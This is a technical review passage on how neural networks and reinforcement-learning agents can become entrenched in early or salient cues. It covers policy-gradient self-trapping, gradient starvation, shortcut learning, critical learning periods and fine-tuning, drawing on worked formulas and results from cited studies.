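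The general formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) has the same structure. For a softmax policy, which is the standard way to turn scores into probabilities, the slope for each action is proportional to how often the agent visits the situation, how probable the action is, and its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Small differences in the starting policy can therefore have a large effect on learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies that both give one of three actions a probability of 0.94. When the best action has a probability of 0.05 and the remaining action 0.01, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. When these two values are swapped, the probability of the best action falls at first, while the policy moves towards an inferior action.

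With exact gradients, such a policy eventually reaches the best action. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) calls the mechanism self-trapping and notes that the escape can take exponential time. It studies a remedy that weights each update by the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, which is high for improbable actions, so that a rare success counts for more. Another remedy uses a cross-entropy update to push the policy directly towards the action that the critic currently rates highest. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) found that this update avoids the trap. However, it also makes the policy depend on the critic's value estimates, so any blocking in the critic could pass to the policy.

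The baseline does affect how individual runs differ, which the average gradient does not show. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken. If the baseline is too low, even a poor action seems to do better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. They called this committal behaviour. In a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, 5 to 22 per cent of runs settled on the option with reward 0, depending on the step size. They also proved that an agent can have a positive probability of choosing that option for ever.

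Noise alone does not explain this. In a second problem, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that gave the gradient estimates equal variance. All 15 plotted runs reached the best option with the higher baseline, but some ended at the second best with the lower one. The critic's estimate of expected reward worked well as a baseline, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) gives conditions under which this baseline guarantees that natural policy gradient finds the best policy. An agent that learns from sampled actions can therefore become permanently entrenched, but this depends on the algorithm. Chung and colleagues proved a favourable convergence result for the ordinary policy gradient in the two-option problem.

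### Bootstrapped critics and entropy bonuses

The baseline b cancels only if it does not depend on the action. Many agents also use the critic to stand in for rewards that they have not yet received, a practice called bootstrapping. They judge an action by

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's prediction for the current situation and V(s′) its prediction for the next one. The action influences s′, so a mistake in V(s′) changes the average policy update.

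Suppose an agent stands at a junction with the wall on the right and, in this level, the coin on the left. A critic that predicts reward only from the wall might assign a value of 1 to the position beside the wall, 0 to the position beside the coin, and 0.5 to the junction. With γ = 1, a step towards the wall yields δ = +0.5 and a step towards the coin yields δ = −0.5, although only the coin gives reward. An error of the opposite sign comes only when the agent arrives and the reward differs from the prediction. Blocking in the critic can therefore affect the policy.

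How much the critic matters depends on how far ahead the agent looks before relying on it. Brown and Young trained their maze agents with a common method in which a parameter λ (unrelated to the λ of the Rescorla–Wagner rule) controls the mix of real rewards and critic estimates. With γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9, as they used, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.21 of its size in judging the present action, compared with 0.60 under discounting alone. With λ = 1, the critic would again be only a baseline.

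Bootstrapping can also give new cues value based on an old cue's value. In second-order conditioning, animals come to respond to a cue that has preceded an already trained cue but never the reward. *Learning to predict* explains this by the term γV(s′), which makes δ positive even though r is zero. The new cue's value is temporary because the reward keeps failing to appear.

An entropy bonus changes the policy's own objective. It adds τh(π), where h measures how random the choice is and τ sets the size of the bonus. Brown and Young derive the resulting slope for a simple model in which an agent either pursues an object or does not:

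(1 − τv) π(1 − π)

The bonus makes v stop at 1/τ instead of growing forever at an ever slower rate. If τ is 0.25, for example, v stops at 4 and π at 0.98, so the agent never reaches the extreme confidence that causes the longest delays in the table.

But a finite target makes blocking of a redundant cue permanent. If training on A alone has already brought v to 1/τ, adding B leaves the weights unchanged. Without the bonus, both weights would keep growing by equal amounts, and B's share of the total would rise towards a half. In Brown and Young's model, each stage of training moves the weights from where the previous stage left them to the nearest point at which the current goal has the value 1/τ. They note that this closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule. An entropy bonus thus limits how long an old cue can keep its advantage over a better one, but preserves its advantage over an equally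 good one.

### How the loss function changes the effect of order

Squared error also gives the weights a finite target, whereas under cross-entropy they can grow without limit. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that if a linear model has many perfect solutions, gradient descent on squared error ends at the one closest to the starting weights. The step size doesn't affect which solution it reaches, as long as training converges.

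In the two-cue example with ε = 0, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is a perfect solution. Each update changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. A critic that starts at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), and one that starts at (1, 0) stays there. When the disagreement rate is above zero, (0, 1) is the only perfect solution, and the effect of the starting weights decays with the half-life calculated above.

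Cross-entropy has no finite solution if the data are separable, which means that some set of weights classifies every case correctly. Larger weights always lower the loss a little further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier's weights then grow as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

from any starting point. Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The starting weights can affect only this remainder, so their influence on the ratio between the weights fades, but only as fast as 1/log t.

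For two redundant cues, ŵ is (½, ½), so B should eventually receive half of the credit even if A had a head start, but this takes a very long time. If A alone has brought the classifier to 99 per cent confidence before B appears, and η is 0.01, B's share is about 10 per cent after 10,000 updates, 27 per cent after a million and 34 per cent after 100 million. The updates shrink because A has already made the loss small, an example of gradient starvation. In any realistic training run, such slow change would be hard to distinguish from permanent blocking.

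When the cues sometimes disagree, ŵ becomes (0, 1), and all the credit should go to B. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed this case in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, for cues trained together from the start. They found that the contribution of the less reliable cue, relative to the reliable one, shrinks only as 1/ln t, and more slowly the rarer the disagreements. In the ±1 example, A's weight settles at ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 2.3 at ε = 0.01, while B's weight keeps growing. A's weight reaches the same level whether or not A was trained first, so the old cue's lasting influence is again due to the rarity of disagreements and not to the order of training.

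Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the effect of rarity in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a misleading cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Networks trained on the larger set relied more on the misleading cue, even though the duplicates added no new images. Nagarajan and colleagues also identify a separate problem that longer training would not fix. If classifying every image by the reliable feature takes much larger weights than classifying only the exceptions, the max-margin solution itself gives some weight to the misleading cue.

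The theorem covers linear classifiers trained by plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes which solution training approaches. Gunasekar and colleagues found that with AdaGrad, a related method, the starting conditions still matter in the limit. For deep networks, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that the influence of the starting weights depends on how large they are and on how far training reduces the loss. *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* (2021) reports that experiments with cross-entropy show a dependence on the starting weights, which the max-margin theory cannot explain.

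### The agent's control over what it sees

All these calculations assume that disagreements arrive at a fixed rate ε, as they would in a Pavlovian experiment. But an agent's policy partly determines which disagreements it experiences. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that this link between learning and data collection can make an agent go through a series of plateaus, learning one thing at a time when it would be better to learn several in parallel.

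In the two-action example, the agent could discover the reward for B with a single unusual choice. In a maze, it may need several in a row. If reaching the coin takes three choices that the policy makes with a probability of 0.01 each, the agent will get there about once in a million attempts. If only 5 per cent of levels have the coin away from the wall, it will succeed about once in 20 million levels. The agent's many failures at the wall can still lower the critic's estimate of the wall's value, but they provide no direct evidence that reaching the coin is rewarded.

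Chung and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which bad updates produce a worse policy, which produces worse updates. They propose collecting data with a different policy that tries every action often enough, and they prove that this leads to the best option in simple choice problems. An agent that collects its own data can find the coin away from the wall in at most the share of levels where the designers moved it, and possibly in fewer.

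## Gradient starvation: a strong feature suppresses a weaker one

Gradient starvation occurs when a network's learning of one feature is suppressed because another feature already lowers the loss. Under cross-entropy, each training example pushes on the weights in proportion to its error, which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and the dog pictures are always brighter. At the start, each picture has an error of 0.5. Once the network has used brightness alone to reach 99 per cent confidence in the correct labels, each picture has an error of 0.01. Ears and whiskers may predict the label just as well, but their weights now receive a fiftieth of the original push. The network still learns about them, but so slowly that training usually ends before it has learned them well.

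### Frequent features and rare ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term. They analysed a class whose members all contain one feature, while only a fraction q of them contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so each is a perfect sign of the class when it is present. They proved that if training stops once the network is confident to a level of 1 − δ about every member of the class, its confidence on an input with only the second feature is at most

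1 / (1 + e^(−q ln((1−δ)/δ)))

If the second feature occurs in a tenth of the examples and training continues to 99.99 per cent confidence, this limit is 72 per cent. This is because the second feature gains weight only from examples that also contain the first, which has already removed most of their error.

Rarity alone would slow the learning of the second feature far less. In a linear version of the example with q = 0.1, the second feature reaches a confidence of about 66 per cent by the time the first reaches 99.99 per cent. Without the first feature, the second would reach about 99.9 per cent in the same number of updates.

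The team also trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened the dogs and darkened the cats. It classified new photographs with the same alteration perfectly, but scored 43.2 per cent on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. This shows that brightness determined its answers. The team concluded that the network had not learned the other features, but a network that had learned to detect whiskers and gave them too little weight could score just as badly.

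### Strength in a linearised network

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, replaced frequency with a more general measure of strength. They studied a linearised network, an approximation for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Its outputs are ŷ = Φθ, where θ lists the changes in the weights since the start and Φ records how strongly each weight affects the output for each training example. Multiplying each row of Φ by that example's label, +1 or −1, gives YΦ, which they split by singular value decomposition:

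YΦ = USVᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, meaning a direction in the space of weights, at right angles to all the others. Its strength s_j, taken from the diagonal of S, is how much a step in that direction changes the outputs. The matrix U records how much of each feature each example contains. The network's response to the features is

z = UᵀYŷ = SVᵀθ

A feature in this sense does not have to be something people have a name for, such as colour. Two cues that always appear together count as a single feature.

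The network minimises cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty of (κ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights. If z* is the response at the optimum, feature 1 starves feature 2 when

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two features (Theorem 2) when s₁² > s₂² and the features are weakly coupled. Weak coupling means that U is the identity matrix plus small off-diagonal entries of size δ, so each example contains a little of both features. Learning feature 1 therefore removes some of the error that would have driven the learning of feature 2. If the features were uncoupled, each would appear only in its own example, and learning one would not affect the other.

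The team illustrated this with two examples, using entries of 0.8 and 0.6 in U, s₂ fixed at 2, and s₁ ranging from 2 to 6. With κ = 1, this increase in s₁ raises z₁* from 1.46 to 3.62 and lowers z₂* from 0.21 to 0.16.

Their two-moons experiment shows a much larger effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. The network had to separate two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the team shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew a boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curve. The small shift had this effect because it removed the last examples that the simpler boundary got wrong.

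### Penalising outputs in place of weights

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs, (κ/2)‖ŷ‖². A network can reduce an example's loss by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the network's confidence on all the other examples that contain it, which the new penalty discourages. With this penalty, the strengths S² cancel out of the equations for the linearised network, so each example's error evolves independently of the others.

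| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with small, deliberately misleading changes | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, with the link between colour and label reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, accuracy on the worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs hardly changed (92.8 against 92.9 per cent). In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond men make up 0.85 per cent of the training images. Spectral decoupling helped with such rare cases but lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. The gains also depended on tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test conditions to choose the settings for the coloured digits, and they tuned four settings for CelebA.

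In the coloured-digit task, a network that relied on colour was using the better predictor of the training labels. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour matched it 80 to 90 per cent of the time in training, but the test reversed this relationship. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. On images with colour but no digit, the networks with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4 per cent, as expected if they followed the reversed colour. The network with spectral decoupling was less certain of these answers, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

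### What the optimum implies about order

The linearised model with weight decay has exactly one optimum, because cross-entropy is convex in the model's weights and the weight-decay penalty curves upwards in every direction. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches that optimum from any starting point, so a network that learned feature 1 first will end with the same weights as one that had both features from the beginning. Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation at the optimum, so their theorem describes overshadowing that depends on the strength of the features and not on the order in which they are learned.

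The optimum divides credit between cues as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does in overshadowing. If two cues with input sizes a and b always appear together, they contribute to the output in the ratio a² : b², which is the ratio of their saliences.

Order can still matter for a long time before the network reaches the optimum. Suppose the network starts learning cue A first, and an equally salient cue B then always accompanies it. The loss gradient changes both weights by the same amount, so only weight decay reduces the difference between them, by a factor of 1 − ηκ per update. The difference halves every ln 2/(ηκ) updates. With η = 0.01, this is about 6,900 updates for κ = 0.01 and about 690,000 for κ = 0.0001. Blocking could therefore last for an entire training run even though it is absent at the optimum.

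Spectral decoupling would not remove this kind of blocking. Its penalty depends only on the outputs, and if A and B always match, every way of dividing the weight between them that produces the same outputs has the same loss. A linear network that already puts all the weight on A will not shift any to B.

In ordinary networks, the features change during training and the loss can have many minima, so different orders of learning may lead to different end states.

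### Represented but given no credit

The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so it computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. A network that ignores a feature may therefore have failed to compute it, or may have computed it but given it too little weight. To distinguish these cases, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the last layer of a trained network and kept the earlier layers fixed. They fitted the new layer on a small data set in which the misleading feature, usually called the spurious feature, no longer predicted the label. The feature that defines the task is called the core feature.

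One test was Waterbirds, in which the network must tell water birds from land birds and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. It rose less, from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent, on a language task that involved judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

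These networks had already learned from many other images or texts, so they may have had the useful features before the spurious ones became relevant. A second experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues avoids this problem by training networks from scratch on images with a 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0 per cent on the worst group in tests where the halves could disagree. Yet a new last layer could accurately classify bottom halves that showed a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, and failed only for cars and trucks, the hardest pair. When the halves disagreed in 1 per cent of the training images, a new last layer could classify all three kinds of bottom half almost as well as networks trained on the bottom halves alone.

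Gradient starvation, then, often limits how much a network learns to use a feature without preventing the network from representing it. This fits the linearised theory, in which the features are fixed and starvation can affect only the network's response to them. Poor performance on conflicting examples, as in the cats-and-dogs experiment, is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a feature.

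Retraining only the last layer does not always make a network robust to spurious features. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that it could improve performance on the worst-performing groups but left the networks susceptible to these features. One reason, according to *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), is that a single output of the earlier layers often mixes core and spurious information. Many image networks average each feature over the whole picture, which blends the object with its background before the last layer can weight them separately.

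Some earlier studies had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the retraining data was as unbalanced as the original. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method works and found that the gains come mainly from a better balance of groups in the retraining data. With the same balance as in the original training, a new last layer did no better than the old one.

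This result also suggests that the mix of training data, rather than the order of learning, made the last layer rely on the spurious feature. A new last layer has no training history, so if the old one relied on that feature only because it had learned it first, replacing it should have helped even with the same mix. Order may still have affected the earlier layers, which retraining the last layer leaves unchanged.

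### How long the better feature takes to catch up

Networks tend to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label as well or better. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and a simple feature that works in training but fails elsewhere a shortcut. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis, reports that no general solution is known. It proposes training repeatedly while blocking updates along the directions that earlier rounds used most, which forces the network to find new features.

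Strength and reliability both affect which feature has the advantage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for simplicity bias in a linear model. The spurious feature's strength multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the disagreement rate, must exceed the core feature's strength. When ε is 0.1, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

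Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much a learned shortcut slows learning of the core feature. If the two features disagree in a share ε of the data, a network that makes the best use of the shortcut alone gives the wrong label a probability of ε when they agree and 1 − ε when they disagree. Each group therefore contributes ε(1 − ε) to the average gradient on the core feature, for a total of 2ε(1 − ε), compared with ½ before the network learned anything. The gradient falls to 4ε(1 − ε) of its original size, which is 36 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 4 per cent at ε = 0.01.

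In these experiments, small networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at ε = 0.01. But one group of neurons continued to compute the shortcut while another learned the core feature, and the last layer kept giving weight to both. The shortcut faded only when it was a poor predictor, at ε of about 0.4.

This persistence may not result from the order of learning. As in the earlier two-cue example with cross-entropy, giving the less reliable feature some weight lowers the loss, whichever feature the network learned first.

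LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the whole course of training for a network with one hidden layer. The core feature was whether two inputs differed, and the shortcut was a single third input. The network learned the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Its high confidence on the majority of examples, where the two features agreed, then suppressed the core feature. They proved that if disagreements are rare enough, the network still follows the shortcut after as much training as it would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut present.

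With a fixed disagreement rate, the core feature can catch up. In a simplified version with one neuron, the shortcut's weight stops growing at √γ, where γ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), and the core feature overtakes it after a time of

ln(√γ/w₀) / (2ε(1 − ε)γ)

Here w₀ is the core feature's initial weight, and time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. With w₀ = 0.01, the time is about 13 at ε = 0.1, 59 at ε = 0.01 and 400 at ε = 0.001. These figures are probably too low for a full network, because in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation at ε = 0.1 the shortcut was still suppressing the core feature when the run ended. In the simplified version, training on the shortcut first would add little to the delay, because the network soon reaches much the same state without that training.

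The amount of data also affects which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A complex feature takes more bits to describe but saves bits on every example, so using it gives a shorter total description only above a certain number of examples. Suppose the core feature is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The shortcut then needs 0.47 extra bits per example at ε = 0.1 and 0.08 at ε = 0.01, so the switch to the core feature should come at about 2,100 and 12,400 examples respectively. In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks shifted gradually. Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each amount of data, so these shifts did not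 depend on what a network had learned earlier.

The optimiser can change which feature the network favours. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel whose position revealed the label to pictures of digits. Stochastic gradient descent tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon, a newer optimiser, learns them together at a similar rate. The network trained with gradient descent relied on the digit for longer than the Muon network when the pixel was faint, but favoured the pixel when it was bright. With the bright pixel, the Muon network made better use of the digit.

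All these studies concern classifiers that are told the right answer. A policy that learns from reward gets only small corrections when it is confidently wrong, as the two-action example showed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a model whose attempts end in success, in an error, or in a fallback that earns part of the reward. As the probability p of any one outcome approaches 1, the size of the policy gradient is at most G(1 − p), where G is a constant. (In reinforcement learning, "gradient starvation" can also mean something else. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for a training method that compares several answers to the same question and gets no gradient if all of them earn the same reward.)

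## Networks taught one feature before another

Gradient starvation can occur even when a network is trained on all the features at once. To test the effect of order, several teams have controlled when each feature becomes available, mostly in supervised learning. Their results seem to conflict, since some networks keep an early feature through long later training and others lose it quickly.

### Why a head start counts for more in a deep network

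Suppose cues A and B always appear together, and a critic should predict a reward of 1. Their contributions to the prediction, a and b, start at 0.1 and 0.01, so A has a small head start. The error is e = 1 − a − b, and t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

In a one-layer network, each contribution is a single weight, and the shared error changes both equally:

da/dt = e and db/dt = e

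The difference between a and b therefore stays at 0.09. Learning stops when a + b = 1, which leaves a at about 0.55 and b at about 0.45.

In a two-layer network, a is the product of two weights, u in the first layer and v in the second. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so du/dt = ve and dv/dt = ue. If the weights are balanced, meaning that u = v, then a = u² and

da/dt = 2u × du/dt = 2ae

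The same steps give db/dt = 2be. Both contributions grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio stays at 10 to 1, and the network ends with a ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ 0.09.

Like the one-layer network, the two-layer network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but it learns differently. Such a stack of layers is called a deep linear network, and *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) analyses how depth affects its training. With D balanced layers, the rule becomes da/dt = Da^(2−2/D)e. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) uses the same rule for the strength of each feature. With three layers, the two cues in the example end at about 0.98 and 0.02.

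This comparison gives both networks the same head start in weight, but they need different amounts of training to reach it. With a step size of 0.01, a two-layer network needs about 120 updates on A alone to raise a from 0.01 to 0.1. In 120 updates, a one-layer network would raise a to 0.70, and after B joined, its weights on A and B would finish at about 0.85 and 0.15. So order can have a large effect in a one-layer network too. Depth adds sensitivity to small early differences, including chance differences between the starting weights.

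If B is the better cue, depth slows the switch without preventing it. Take the ±1 cues from the earlier half-life calculation, with A pretrained to almost 1 and B's unused weights still giving b = 0.01. When disagreements are rare, the cases of agreement keep a + b close to 1, and on average

db/dt = 8εb(1 − b)²

B grows at a rate proportional to b, so it grows slowly at first. It catches up with A at t ≈ 0.70/ε. With ε and the step size both at 0.01, that takes about 7,000 updates, compared with 3,470 in the one-layer network. If b starts at 0.0001, it takes about 13,000. If both of B's weights start at exactly zero, B never catches up, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight.

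### Critical learning periods

A critical learning period is a time early in development when a temporary deficit can do permanent damage. A kitten with one eye covered during this period can permanently lose sight in that eye. The usual explanation is that the brain becomes less able to change with age. Kleinman and colleagues show that competition to reduce a shared error can produce a similar pattern in a network whose capacity to change stays the same.

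Their network adds the outputs of two pathways, A and B, each a deep linear network receiving the same input. To imitate a covered eye, the team temporarily froze B's weights and let A learn to correct the remaining error. They ran this from 100 random starting points. Freezing B for the first 15 of 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) made A take over more of the feature, and the effect grew as they increased the depth from 2 to 13 layers. Freezing B from epoch 100 to 115 made almost no difference.

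In a larger simulation with four-layer pathways, freezing B for the first 150 epochs left A with all the features. When the same freeze began at epoch 400, it affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and at epoch 750 it had almost no effect. These networks learn strong features before weak ones, so each feature has its own critical period, which ends once the network has learned that feature and no error is left for the pathways to divide.

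The pathway could still learn after being frozen. In another simulation, the team froze B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from carrying the second-strongest feature. Once released, B learned only that feature. This resembles unblocking, because B learned where A had left an error.

In these simulations, the whole network always learned the same relation between input and output. Timing affected only how the pathways divided the work, which someone could detect from the network's answers only by disabling a pathway. The pathways also differ from cues because they both receive the same information and cannot indicate different answers.

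The first pathway's advantage also depends on small steps. Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that larger steps can undo it. The loss curves more steeply around a solution in which one pathway carries the whole feature than around one in which several share it. If the steps are too large for the steeper solution, the updates overshoot, and the resulting oscillations shift part of the feature from the dominant pathway to the others. According to their formulas, for two 20-layer pathways and a target of 1, this begins at a step size of 0.1, and at about 0.19 the pathways end up equal. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small non-linear network. With only two layers, sharing doesn't make the loss flatter, so large steps would not remove the head start in the two-layer example.

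Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion to test whether early training can change a network's answers. The network is given some entries of a 100 × 100 table and must fill in the rest, which is possible because a small number of underlying patterns generate the whole table. The team first trained networks on a table generated by ten patterns, then for 30,000 epochs on a table generated by five. Long training on the first table made a three-layer network worse at completing the second when 2,000 entries were known, but not when 3,000 or 4,000 were. Starting with a table generated by two patterns did no harm, even with 2,000 known entries.

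When the network is given few entries, many different tables fit them, and the one it learns depends on its starting weights. More entries rule out wrong tables, much as examples where cues conflict rule out wrong ways of dividing credit between them.

Ordinary image networks have critical periods as well. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeats an experiment by Achille and colleagues, who trained networks on blurred images before switching to clear ones. Starting with blurred images lowered the final accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, even after 160 epochs of normal training. Long pretraining on a set of only 1,000 images lowered it further. Researchers who study agents call such lasting harm to later learning primacy bias. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the networks were still using a feature they had learned from the early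 images.

### Learning order and the strength of a representation

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) controlled the order of learning directly. They trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a string of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. Some networks learned both features together, while others mastered one before starting to train on the second. They ran each condition ten times with different random seeds.

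After training, the team measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. They predicted each unit's activity from the feature's value and calculated the share of the layer's total variance that these predictions explained.

When the networks learned both features together, the easy one explained far more of the variance, even though the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while they were learning the hard feature. Pretraining on the easy feature changed little, since the networks learn it first anyway. Pretraining on the hard feature narrowed the gap but did not close it. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy one overtook it soon after the networks began training on it.

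Part of the remaining gap came from how it was measured. A network can work out whether a sum is odd in several ways, each with different intermediate results, and the first measure counted only the final result. Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, and this showed that learning a feature first strengthens its representation. Pretraining the hard feature removed the gap and in some cases slightly reversed it, while training both features together still left a large gap.

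However, each network had to learn both features, because each feature had its own output and its own right answer, and using one could not reduce the error on the other. The experiment shows that the order of learning can affect internal representations even when behaviour is the same, but it cannot show that a network will keep basing a decision on the feature it learned first when a better one is also available.

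A stronger representation might still affect which feature a network later relies on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. This fits the earlier link between salience and input size. A feature learned early could gain the same advantage, but the experiment compared easy and hard features, so it does not isolate any effect of order.

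The effect of order appeared weaker in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, than in the small networks, at least near the output. In the part of the transformer that encodes the input, however, the ranking of the features changed little once the network had learned the first few.

### Fine-tuning that leaves an early cue in place

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on a new, usually much smaller dataset. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes a network's reliance on a misleading cue. They added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and placed the box so that its position revealed the class. They trained networks on a mixture of images with and without boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes.

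The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks whose original training data had boxes in 60 per cent of the images. In the third test, the box was in a random position. In the last test, the box was in the correct position but the photograph came from a random class, so a high score means the network followed the box.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
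| Fine-tuning, small steps | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| New last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks could recognise objects in images without a box, but they followed the box whenever one appeared. Testing only on box-free images would not have revealed this.

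The networks kept relying on the box because fine-tuning never included boxes in the wrong positions. The result therefore doesn't show that an early cue withstands correction. To test that, an experimenter would need to add such boxes. The result also doesn't isolate an effect of order. The networks had come to rely on the box even though 40 per cent of the original training images had none, so adding more images without a box later would not be expected to remove that reliance.

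Two conditions did change the networks' behaviour. One was a large step size, although Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps can also destroy useful features. The other was original training in which a box in every image gave the right answer. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects, so they had to develop a new way of classifying images during fine-tuning. Complete reliance on the early cue made change more likely because it left the networks with large errors once the cue was gone.

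Lubana and colleagues explain these differences using the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the network's weights. Two trained networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Fine-tuning with small or medium steps usually produced a network that was linearly connected to the original and relied on the same cue. They conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering the neurons, the two must use different features.

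The paper's own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, applies this idea. It pushes the weights towards a region separated from the original solution by high loss, and trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly whether or not they contain the box. This training requires images that contain the box. The method largely removed reliance on the box for CIFAR-10, as the last row of the table shows, but only partly removed it on a harder set with 100 classes. When 60 per cent of the original images in that set had the cue, the networks scored 42.7 per cent without the cue, 65.0 per cent with a correct one and 36.4 per cent with a random one.

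### Networks that forget the first feature

Other networks lose what they learned first as soon as they train on something else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the main reason they mix tasks during training instead of presenting them in blocks.

In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) gave networks picture puzzles. Each puzzle showed five images in which one feature, such as the size or number of shapes, increased steadily, and the network had to pick the next image from four options. The networks adjusted their weights while working on each puzzle but received no feedback on their choices.

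The networks trained on 15,000 puzzles about size and then 15,000 about number, or in the reverse order. Either way, they ended up better only at puzzles about the second feature. They learned it quickly, and their improvement on the first soon faded. This is close to the opposite of entrenchment. One likely reason is that these networks reduce each image to a single value, which cannot track size and number separately, so learning one feature overwrites the other.

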